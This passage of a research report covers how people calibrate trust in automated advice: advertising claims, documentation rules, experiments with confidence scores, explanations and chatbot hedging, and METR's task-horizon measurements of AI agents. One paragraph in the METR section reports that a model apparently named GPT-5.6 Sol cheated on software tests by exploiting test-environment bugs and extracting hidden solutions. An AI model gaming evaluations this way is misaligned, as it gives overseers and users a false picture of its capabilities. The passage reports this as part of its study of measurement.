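In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the features required active supervision, but the department argued that the disclaimer contradicted the names and did not undo their misleading effect. In Lee and See's terms this is poor coherence, because Tesla's two statements about purpose conflict and people go by the more prominent one.

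In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the use of "Autopilot" was misleading and violated state law. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing, and it did not suspend the company's licences. This is a state agency's finding about advertising, so it does not establish that the name caused any particular crash. Under the finding, however, a product name counts as a claim about what the product can do, and fine print cannot undo that claim.

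### From the document to the person at the screen

The formats are written for different readers. Engineers and researchers read model cards. The instructions under Article 13 go to the deployer. For a hospital system, that is the hospital, and the nurse who sees the alarm may never open them. The American rule required access for a limited set of identified users, which did not have to include every clinician on a ward.

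Information can be lost at each step. Suppose 80 percent of hospitals put a tool's main limitation into their training, 60 percent of staff attend and half of those remember it when it matters. Then

$$
0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.24,
$$

and about one clinician in four knows the limitation at the bedside, although the document was complete and correct.

The practitioners who tested Microsoft's guidelines found the same gap. One of them saw nothing in an e-mail program's interface about how well its filter worked, but counted the guideline as followed because there was a warning on the help page that the filter would make mistakes and improve with use. That could satisfy someone checking the product for compliance, but a user who misses an important message because the filter hid it has probably never seen the page. Even people who have heard of a limit may not recognise it in use. Seppelt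 and Lee's drivers knew the braking limit of their cruise control and still reacted late without a display.

Besides documentation, the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much (Article 14). Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies decide how to show the limitations described in the instructions on screen, and Article 13 does not require a test of whether overseers know them.

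The running app's message about street lights suggests one way to do this. Its designers took a gap in the data that would normally be described in a document and told users about it at the hour when it matters. A hospital tool could do the same. If its instructions state that accuracy is lower for patients under 18, the software can display that sentence whenever a nurse opens the record of a 16-year-old. This works for limits the software can detect, such as age or time of day, but nurses and soldiers still depend on what someone told them beforehand about other limits, such as the supply robot's failure to recognise the marsh.

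## Experiments with machine-learned advice, 2018 to 2026

An engineer can print a pump controller's rule on its panel, but a classifier, a program that learns from many labelled examples how to sort cases into categories, may have no rule short enough to print. Its mistakes can also look arbitrary to the person using it. Designers can still show users how often the classifier is right, its confidence in the current case, or which features of the case led to its answer. From about 2018, researchers compared these options in online experiments. Many were far larger than the simulator studies, but most participants were paid volunteers with no training in the task.

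### Wrong answers corrected and right answers kept

The share of right advice that people accept is a poor measure of how well they use it, because they often had the same answer already. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that avoid this problem. A person answers, sees the advice and answers again, and researchers then look only at cases where her first answer differed from the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are

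$$
\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}, \qquad
\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}} .
$$

Suppose a doctor judges 100 photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious, and a classifier then gives its own answer for each. She does this once without explanations of the classifier's answers and once with them, using equally difficult sets of photographs.

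| First answer | Advice | Photographs | Finally right, no explanations | Finally right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 81 | 81 |

Without explanations, her RAIR is 12/20 and her RSR is 9/15, both 60 percent. With explanations, her RAIR rises to 75 percent and her RSR falls to 40 percent. She has become more willing to follow the classifier whether or not it is right, which a researcher who looked only at the total of 81 would miss.

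For yes-or-no questions, the two measures also determine how accurate she is in the end. Let *a* be the share of cases in which she and the classifier are both right at first, *b* the share in which only the classifier is right, and *c* the share in which only she is right. If she keeps every answer that the advice confirms, her final accuracy is

$$
a + b \cdot \text{RAIR} + c \cdot \text{RSR} .
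$$

The classifier alone would score *a* + *b*, so she improves on it only if

$$
c \cdot \text{RSR} \;>\; b\,(1 - \text{RAIR}) .
$$

The left side shows the classifier's errors that the doctor prevents, and the right side shows the errors she makes by rejecting good advice. She prevents 9 errors and makes 8 without explanations, and prevents 6 and makes 5 with them. In both cases, she gets one more photograph right than the classifier does.

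The measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Many jobs do not require this, and it may change how people treat the advice. Researchers have also not agreed on one scheme for classifying reliance. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review found little research on whether any of the schemes is valid across fields.

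### Accuracy claimed and accuracy observed

People can judge a model by the accuracy its maker reports from tests on old data, or by the results they see as they use it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how much each affects trust. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. After each first answer, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases, and others had read no figure. All saw the same predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed each participant their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent.

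Before this screen appeared, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate generally switched to its answer more often than the others did. The claimed accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 percent after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each right answer made no significant difference.

The other two experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy in the first half of the tasks. When the model was right in only 55 percent of those tasks, claims of 60 and 90 percent accuracy no longer had significantly different effects, though claims of 50 and 90 percent still did. Observed accuracy influenced switching regardless of the claimed accuracy.

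Participants had good reason to keep giving the claim some weight, because 20 tasks are a small sample. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, 16 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Eleven right answers are compatible with 32 to 77 percent, which rules out a claim of 90. People seem to have adjusted in the right direction, but the rate of switching measures only the level of trust, so it is unknown whether they adjusted by the right amount. They also could not have used a single accuracy figure for all 40 tasks, claimed or observed, to decide which predictions to reject.

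Yin and colleagues also explored why trust changed after the screen. The results fit the idea that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if it had scored higher, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy. This strengthens the case for showing the user's own record next to the automation's, since people make the comparison anyway.

Simply displaying an accuracy figure can also persuade people to follow a model. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, than when they saw no figure. Adding an explanation in frequencies (so many right out of so many) reduced the effect, until a stated accuracy of 50 percent had almost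 the same influence as no figure. This supports Lee and See's guess that frequencies and percentages produce different levels of trust, and it gives designers a simple way to keep a poor figure from seeming impressive.

### Why confidence did not improve decisions

A confidence score for each case should be more useful than an average accuracy figure, and earlier displays of this kind had helped pilots deal with icing. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested such scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, using a classifier that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The 72 participants made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the model's. Half were told how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Some participants also had to choose without seeing the model's prediction.

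Without confidence scores, participants chose the model about equally often whether its prediction was nearly certain or close to a guess. With the scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, even if they could not see its prediction. The scores improved the resolution of their trust but not their final accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping errors. The incomes that were hard for the model to predict were also hard for the participants. Participants were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, even the lowest. In the formula, *c*, the share of cases in which only the person is right, was too small.

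In the earlier icing example, the pilot was right in 70 percent of encounters regardless of the aid's confidence. If her accuracy instead fell to 55 percent when the aid's confidence was 60 percent, and to 35 percent when it was 40 percent, she should always follow the aid, and even a perfectly accurate confidence display would not make her right more often.

To give some participants an advantage over the model, the researchers trained a second model without marital status, the most informative item in the profile, and told these participants that only they could see that item. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the model or to their overall accuracy. But the second model was only one percentage point less accurate than the first, so the remaining items evidently carried most of the same information, and seeing marital status gave participants little advantage. By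 contrast, the alerts in the IMPACT experiments gave operators information about rough seas or blocked roads that the agent did not have.

The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small gain in accuracy. But the reasoning behind the result does not depend on sample size. A doctor who has only the photograph the classifier was given may well make the same mistakes. If she also knows that the mole has doubled in size since spring, she can use a low confidence score to decide when to rely on that knowledge. Before adding a confidence display, a hospital should therefore check whether its doctors do better than the classifier on cases where the classifier's confidence is low.

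Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) followed up the speed-dating experiments in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showing people a model's accuracy and confidence together. Claimed and observed accuracy generally had more influence than confidence on whether people followed the model, especially once they had seen it perform. A confidence score can therefore lose some of its effect if the screen also shows a single high average accuracy.

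### Explanations and agreement

By 2020 several studies had reported that people decide better when a model explains its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that nearly all of these studies had used models much more accurate than their users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87 percent of the time. Under these conditions anything that makes people agree more with the model improves their score, even if they do not understand the explanation.

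Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. A control group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was coloured highlights on the words that had counted most towards the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

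On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw highlights were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. On the book reviews and logic questions, people also benefited from the advice but not from the explanations.

The average combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the model's answers made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. The invented table of moles shows the same pattern, with RAIR rising and RSR falling. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the model was wrong. People could easily spot most of those errors, which may have taught them to be suspicious.

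The researchers also tried an adaptive version. When the model's confidence was below its median for the task, the screen also gave reasons for the second most likely answer. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the model's answer to a logic question still has to choose the right one from the other three.

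Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did not improve accuracy either, so poor explanations were not the whole problem. But on the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw the adaptive version with human-chosen highlights found the model's assistance helpful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the model's confidence. A company that relied on user feedback would probably add the highlights.

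People may not notice when an explanation misrepresents the model. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared explanations that closely reflected a classifier's workings with ones that did not. When the classifier was 97 percent accurate, average reported trust was 2.7 in both cases, and people felt they understood the classifier about equally well (3.9 and 3.7). These explanations fail Liao and Sundar's test for a warranted cue, which is that trust should change when the underlying quality does.

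Schemmer and colleagues had a more favourable result when they applied their own measures. They showed 199 people hotel reviews with a classifier's verdict, and half of the participants also saw highlighted words. Without highlights, people switched to right advice in 30 percent of cases and to wrong advice in 28 percent, so they barely distinguished between the two. Highlights raised the rate of switching to right advice (RAIR) to 39 percent. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 31 percent with highlights, which put RSR at 69 percent instead of 72, but this difference was not significant.

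This suggests that highlights can teach people something about fake reviews, and Bansal's results do not rule that out. But the gain in RAIR was barely significant (p = 0.05), and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, a much higher error rate than a company would tolerate in a product.

The form of the explanation also seems to affect the trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only named important features, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the fall in RSR could be anywhere between 1 and 25 percent. Examples may help in jobs where rejecting good advice is a worse mistake than accepting bad advice, and do harm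 where the reverse is true.

### A simple model with its workings in view

Lee and See's recommendation to simplify the algorithm had not been directly tested in 2004. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came close to testing it. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw how much each feature added to the price, such as 350,000 dollars per bathroom, and others saw only the prediction. For the apartments used to compare all the groups, both models made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

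People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, which is the aim of the advice to simplify and reveal. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a closed box, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better on average by copying the model. Participants who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model were worse at guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices than any other group, including those who saw the same model as a closed box.

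The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overvalued it because the two extra bathrooms alone added 700,000 dollars. People who saw the model's workings could have found the mistake in the figure for bathrooms, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to American averages, had the same result.

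In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and showing its workings no longer did harm. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and those participants corrected the model more. Showing the workings made no significant difference when the message was present, but again did harm when it was absent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

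The message resembles another 2004 recommendation, to show the range of applications. It drew attention to a case unlike those the model worked well on, just when the participant had to decide. Like the running app's warning about street lights, it depended on someone foreseeing the problem. A real product would need a second program to recognise unusual cases, and that program would miss some.

These experiments weaken the case for simplicity less than they appear to. They compared equally accurate models, used by people who had practised on at most ten apartments. An estate agent who used the two-feature model for a year might learn to distrust it for small apartments with two bathrooms, and this would be harder to learn from a model whose workings were hidden. The experiments do refute the assumption that someone who can predict a model's answers will therefore notice when they are wrong.

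### Should designers show performance or process?

In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (2022), John Zerilli, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller reviewed such findings and questioned the emphasis on explanations. They want users to be vigilant, a stance midway between rejecting an algorithm and leaving everything to it. They argue that accuracy figures and confidence scores may be more useful than explanations for keeping users vigilant.

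Much of the evidence fits their view. Zhang's participants used confidence scores to tell strong predictions from weak ones. Those who saw a bar chart of the model's reasons did not, though there were only nine of them. In Bansal's experiments, explanations gave no benefit beyond that of showing the model's answer and confidence. An accurate confidence score also falls when the model is less likely to be right, while an explanation can look equally good for a right answer and a wrong one. People can also count a model's errors without understanding how it works.

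Zhang's experiment showed that performance information can alert a person that the model may be wrong but does not help her find the right answer. An explanation can help her find it. If a classifier highlights an irregular border that a doctor had overlooked, for example, she can look at the border again and make up her own mind. A person who has to correct the model may therefore need information about both its performance and its process.

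In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the model's answer, but the reader still has to consider the whole review to check it. A route drawn through a maze is easier to verify, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in five studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze.

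Effort may also explain why the fuller display barely increased the number of bad plans that Tatasciore's participants rejected, because they could verify the Recommender's calculation only by comparing it with a map, factor by factor. Evidence that people can check may encourage more caution than a plausible argument. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of language models, found that using the underlying evidence was associated with lower reported reliance, and using explanations with higher reported reliance. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may have looked at the evidence more often.

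Explanations may also fail because people do not think about them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing advice and an explanation. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others did, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

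The price experiment in which people first made their own estimates supports the same conclusion. Committing to an answer first takes time. A doctor with 100 photographs to judge could do it for each one, but a pilot with ice on the wings could not. A product team would also have to keep a feature that its users dislike, which is hard if the team measures success by user satisfaction.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes the gentler approach of offering an explanation only when the user's trust is low. This may prompt wary users to reconsider good advice, without giving trusting users a persuasive text they might accept unexamined. The program would need to estimate each user's trust from moment to moment. It would also need to determine whether distrust was justified, because otherwise it would most often give explanations to the users who had noticed its mistakes.

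Explanations are also useful to engineers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the misleading apartment only because they saw how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. An engineer who finds such a flaw can fix it or tell users when the model is inaccurate. Users then benefit from knowledge of the model's process in the form of information about its performance, which they are better able to use.

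For a busy person with little training, this favours showing performance first, with separate figures for different situations if possible. An explanation is worth including only if it points to something the user can check in a few seconds. Lee and See recommended both kinds of information without ranking them, and users of the simple controllers they had in mind could often make that check by glancing at an intermediate result.

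### Combined results and newer experiments

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in decisions between people who received a model's advice with explanations and people who received the advice alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a broader meta-analysis in 2024, covering 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, and results were better on tasks in which people created something. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed the result.

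The combination also tended to beat both people and the AI when people were better alone, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The formula shows why the second result is hard to avoid. Suppose only the model is right in 30 of 100 cases and only the person is right in 5. Even if she never gives up a right answer, she has to accept the model's correction in more than 25 of the 30 cases for the two together to beat the model alone.

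An average over 106 experiments does not show that every display is useless, and neither did the meta-analyses of transparency in control rooms. Most of the experiments were not designed to give people knowledge that the AI lacked. Matching the AI alone is also a strict standard for a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge. The more relevant comparison for the hospital may be with the doctor alone, and on that comparison the combination did better on average.

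Later experiments mostly repeat the pattern for explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8 percent. Seeing the explanations increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 percent. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

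Participants who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an answer that contradicted their own, with the odds falling by 42 percent for each point on the confidence scale. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, and *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people were more accurate when they felt more confident. Explanations that raise confidence without improving accuracy make confidence a less reliable signal of when to seek help, and people have few other signals.

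*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations together with something close to Lee and See's intermediate results. The AI used more than one kind of data, and participants saw either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind. Explanations increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, but the difference was not significant. Splitting the recommendation measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice. An operator who sees a constant flow reading while the tank level falls knows that one of the two must be wrong. Two recommendations that agree may instead look like independent confirmation, even if the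 same model produced both.

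## Chatbots and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

A classifier gives one answer at a time, which the user can accept or reject, while a chatbot writes whole paragraphs. An AI agent, as companies now use the term, carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running code and changing files. Chatbots and agents both depend on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from a vast amount of it.

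Microsoft (2024) keeps the usual definition of appropriate reliance for such systems, but it is hard to apply to a long text. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot for a tax report with 40 statements, and each statement independently has a 98 percent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

$$
0.98^{40} \approx 0.45 .
$$

More than half of such reports would contain an error, even though nearly every sentence is correct. An agent that must get 40 steps right in a row faces the same odds, unless it corrects its mistakes along the way. The accountant therefore needs to know which statement or step to check, and an overall opinion of the system is not specific enough for that.

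### Doubt in words

A chatbot can mark doubtful statements with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from an invented search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four answers were right and four were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". People in all four groups could also look things up elsewhere.

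| Group | Same answer as the search engine | Right answers | Wish to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts | 80.9 percent | 63.9 percent | 3.25 |
| First-person doubts | 74.8 percent | 72.8 percent | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubts | 77.6 percent | 67.9 percent | 3.36 |
| No search engine | 58.4 percent | 74.2 percent | |

Only the group that saw doubts expressed in the first person was significantly more accurate than the group that saw none. But its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other group that saw doubts, so it is uncertain whether the first person works better.

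The researchers placed the doubts at random, not on the answers most likely to be wrong. In the first-person group, a doubt lowered people's accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the search engine was right, and raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when it was wrong. If the search engine is right with probability *p*, random doubts improve accuracy only if

$$
8.4\,(1-p) > 3.0\,p , \qquad \text{that is, } p < 0.74 .
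$$

These rough estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why the doubts helped in this experiment. Half the answers were wrong, so almost any caution was useful. A system that is right 95 percent of the time would have to express doubt selectively.

Of the 186 people who saw expressions of doubt, 102 thought the search engine had been unable to answer the question properly. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. If a company adds the same phrase to every medical answer for legal reasons, the suspicion about liability is justified, and the phrase no longer helps people decide what to check.

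The choice of phrase also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different openings:

| Opening | Share of answers relied on |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96 percent |
| "I would answer it's" | 68 percent |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52 percent |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16 percent |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4 percent |

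The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. Small differences may therefore be due to chance, but the drop to 4 percent is too large for that. Yet "I'm not sure" was the expression of doubt that chat models produced most often. If a model is right 60 percent of the time when it uses this phrase, people who ignore those answers miss many correct ones. Kim's participants still agreed with 73 percent of the answers that began with a first-person expression of doubt, perhaps because a full paragraph with links followed.

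### A model's confidence and its readers' confidence

To express doubt selectively, a chatbot needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. A language model calculates probabilities for possible continuations of a text. When it answers a multiple-choice question with B, the probability of B relative to A, C and D can serve as a confidence score. Users normally do not see this score.

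In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with readers' estimates. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. To measure resolution, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

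| Model | Model's own score | Readers of its ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1 percent | 58.9 percent |
| PaLM 2 | 74.6 percent | 60.2 percent |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 percent | 59.2 percent |

The models' scores thus contained useful information that was missing from their explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, much as detailed pictures had made pilots more willing to follow an aid.

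In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's score. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and had better resolution. This was a simulation from existing data, so a product that chose its wording this way would still need its own test.

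Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate when the wording matched the score. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Most had no specialist knowledge to draw on. Zhang's participants, who predicted incomes from census data, had the same problem.

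Chatbot users can often look for another source, so expressions of doubt may be most useful when they come with something to check. In a preliminary experiment that varied both expressions of doubt and citations, people checked citations more often when the answer included doubt. Doubt made them less willing to adopt an answer if the citation did not match it, but had little effect if the citation matched. The models in all these experiments are now old, and newer ones may word expressions of doubt better or worse.

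### Why an agent's task horizon can mislead

The best-known record of agents' performance comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

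In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had published, 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its horizon at 80 percent success was only 27 minutes, a figure The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also reported. An accountant who has read "nearly five hours" and gives the model a half-hour job should expect the model to fail at least one time in five, even if her work resembles METR's tasks.

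METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes, it has the form

$$
P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\,b}} ,
$$

where *h*₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two published values for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that *b* is about 0.58. Extending the curve gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | Task length |
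|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80 percent | 27 minutes |
| 90 percent | 7 minutes |
| 95 percent | 2 minutes |
| 99 percent | 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations and provide little evidence of the agent's real reliability. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the table shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate a user needs.

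Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent standard does not address reliability at all. METR replies to such concerns that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown in similar ways, and it expects the same at higher levels. This may be true of the long-term trend, but a new model can depart from it. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 percent, but its 80 percent horizon was slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Users who switched because of the record would have had no reason to check half-hour jobs less carefully.

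Newer models have longer horizons, but the estimates have become less certain:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating |

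Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set an upper limit on the model's time horizon. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its time horizon is more than twenty times as long if METR counts these runs as successes rather than failures. The same problem can affect the success record shown on an agent's own screen if the software counts a task as done because a test passed.

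Even a precise horizon would not show users which tasks to delegate. In METR's example, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows only the average of about 50 percent must check everything, but one who can recognise the tasks that always succeed can delegate those with little checking. As with the harbour operator's clear and foggy pictures, the remedy is to give separate figures for kinds of task that the user can tell apart.

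METR's tasks are also cleaner than most office work. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and require no knowledge of earlier conversations. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI figures showing that the 80 percent horizon on the company's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam's comparison is with forecasts, so it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

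### A record that expires

Each new model version makes the existing record less relevant. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every model. After its May 2026 update, METR's list still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The estimate for a model can also change even if the model does not. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimates changed, which METR (2026) attributed mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

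Records may also be going out of date faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible. Anthropic had most of the evidence METR found most useful removed from the published report, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate.

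A firm can partly protect itself by keeping a set of its own past tasks with verified answers and running them on every new version. But if the agent gets 45 of 50 invoices right, its true success rate could be anywhere from 78 to 97 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The test would detect a large drop but could easily miss a fall from 95 to 88 percent. Results from earlier versions can help with the estimate, as long as the display shows them separately, because a better average does not guarantee improvement on every kind of invoice.

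### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots explain their answers without being asked, and many can add links to sources. In August 2024, researchers tested both features with 308 American adults, who answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The questions were hard enough that people without help did worse than chance.

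| Theta's answer came with | Users right when Theta was right | Users right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2 percent | 21.8 percent |
| Explanation | 78.2 percent | 17.2 percent |
| Sources | 73.4 percent | 31.8 percent |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 percent | 23.1 percent |

As in many classifier experiments, explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether or not it was right. Sources helped in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources improved results when Theta was right but removed most of the sources' protection against its errors. By these figures, if the chatbot were right more than 57 percent of the time, users would get more answers right with sources and explanations than with sources alone. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore keep the explanations, but that could be the wrong choice for medical or legal questions,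 because users would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click. Part of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. Even those who clicked usually answered wrongly in these cases, so a link to a whole page may not be enough. A designer could show the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim, so that users can compare the two more easily.

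Some of Theta's explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, and with 83.3 percent when it did not. The contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 questions and were not controlled by the researchers, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the lower agreement.

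A contradiction, like the pump controller's stuck flow reading, shows the accountant that something is wrong even if she does not know the correct value. Software could highlight such conflicts, or ask the model the same question several times and show where the answers differ.

Asking a chatbot for more text is less promising. In interviews before the experiment, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions and then tried suggested follow-up prompts, such as one asking why an answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

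### Displayed reasoning, plans and logs

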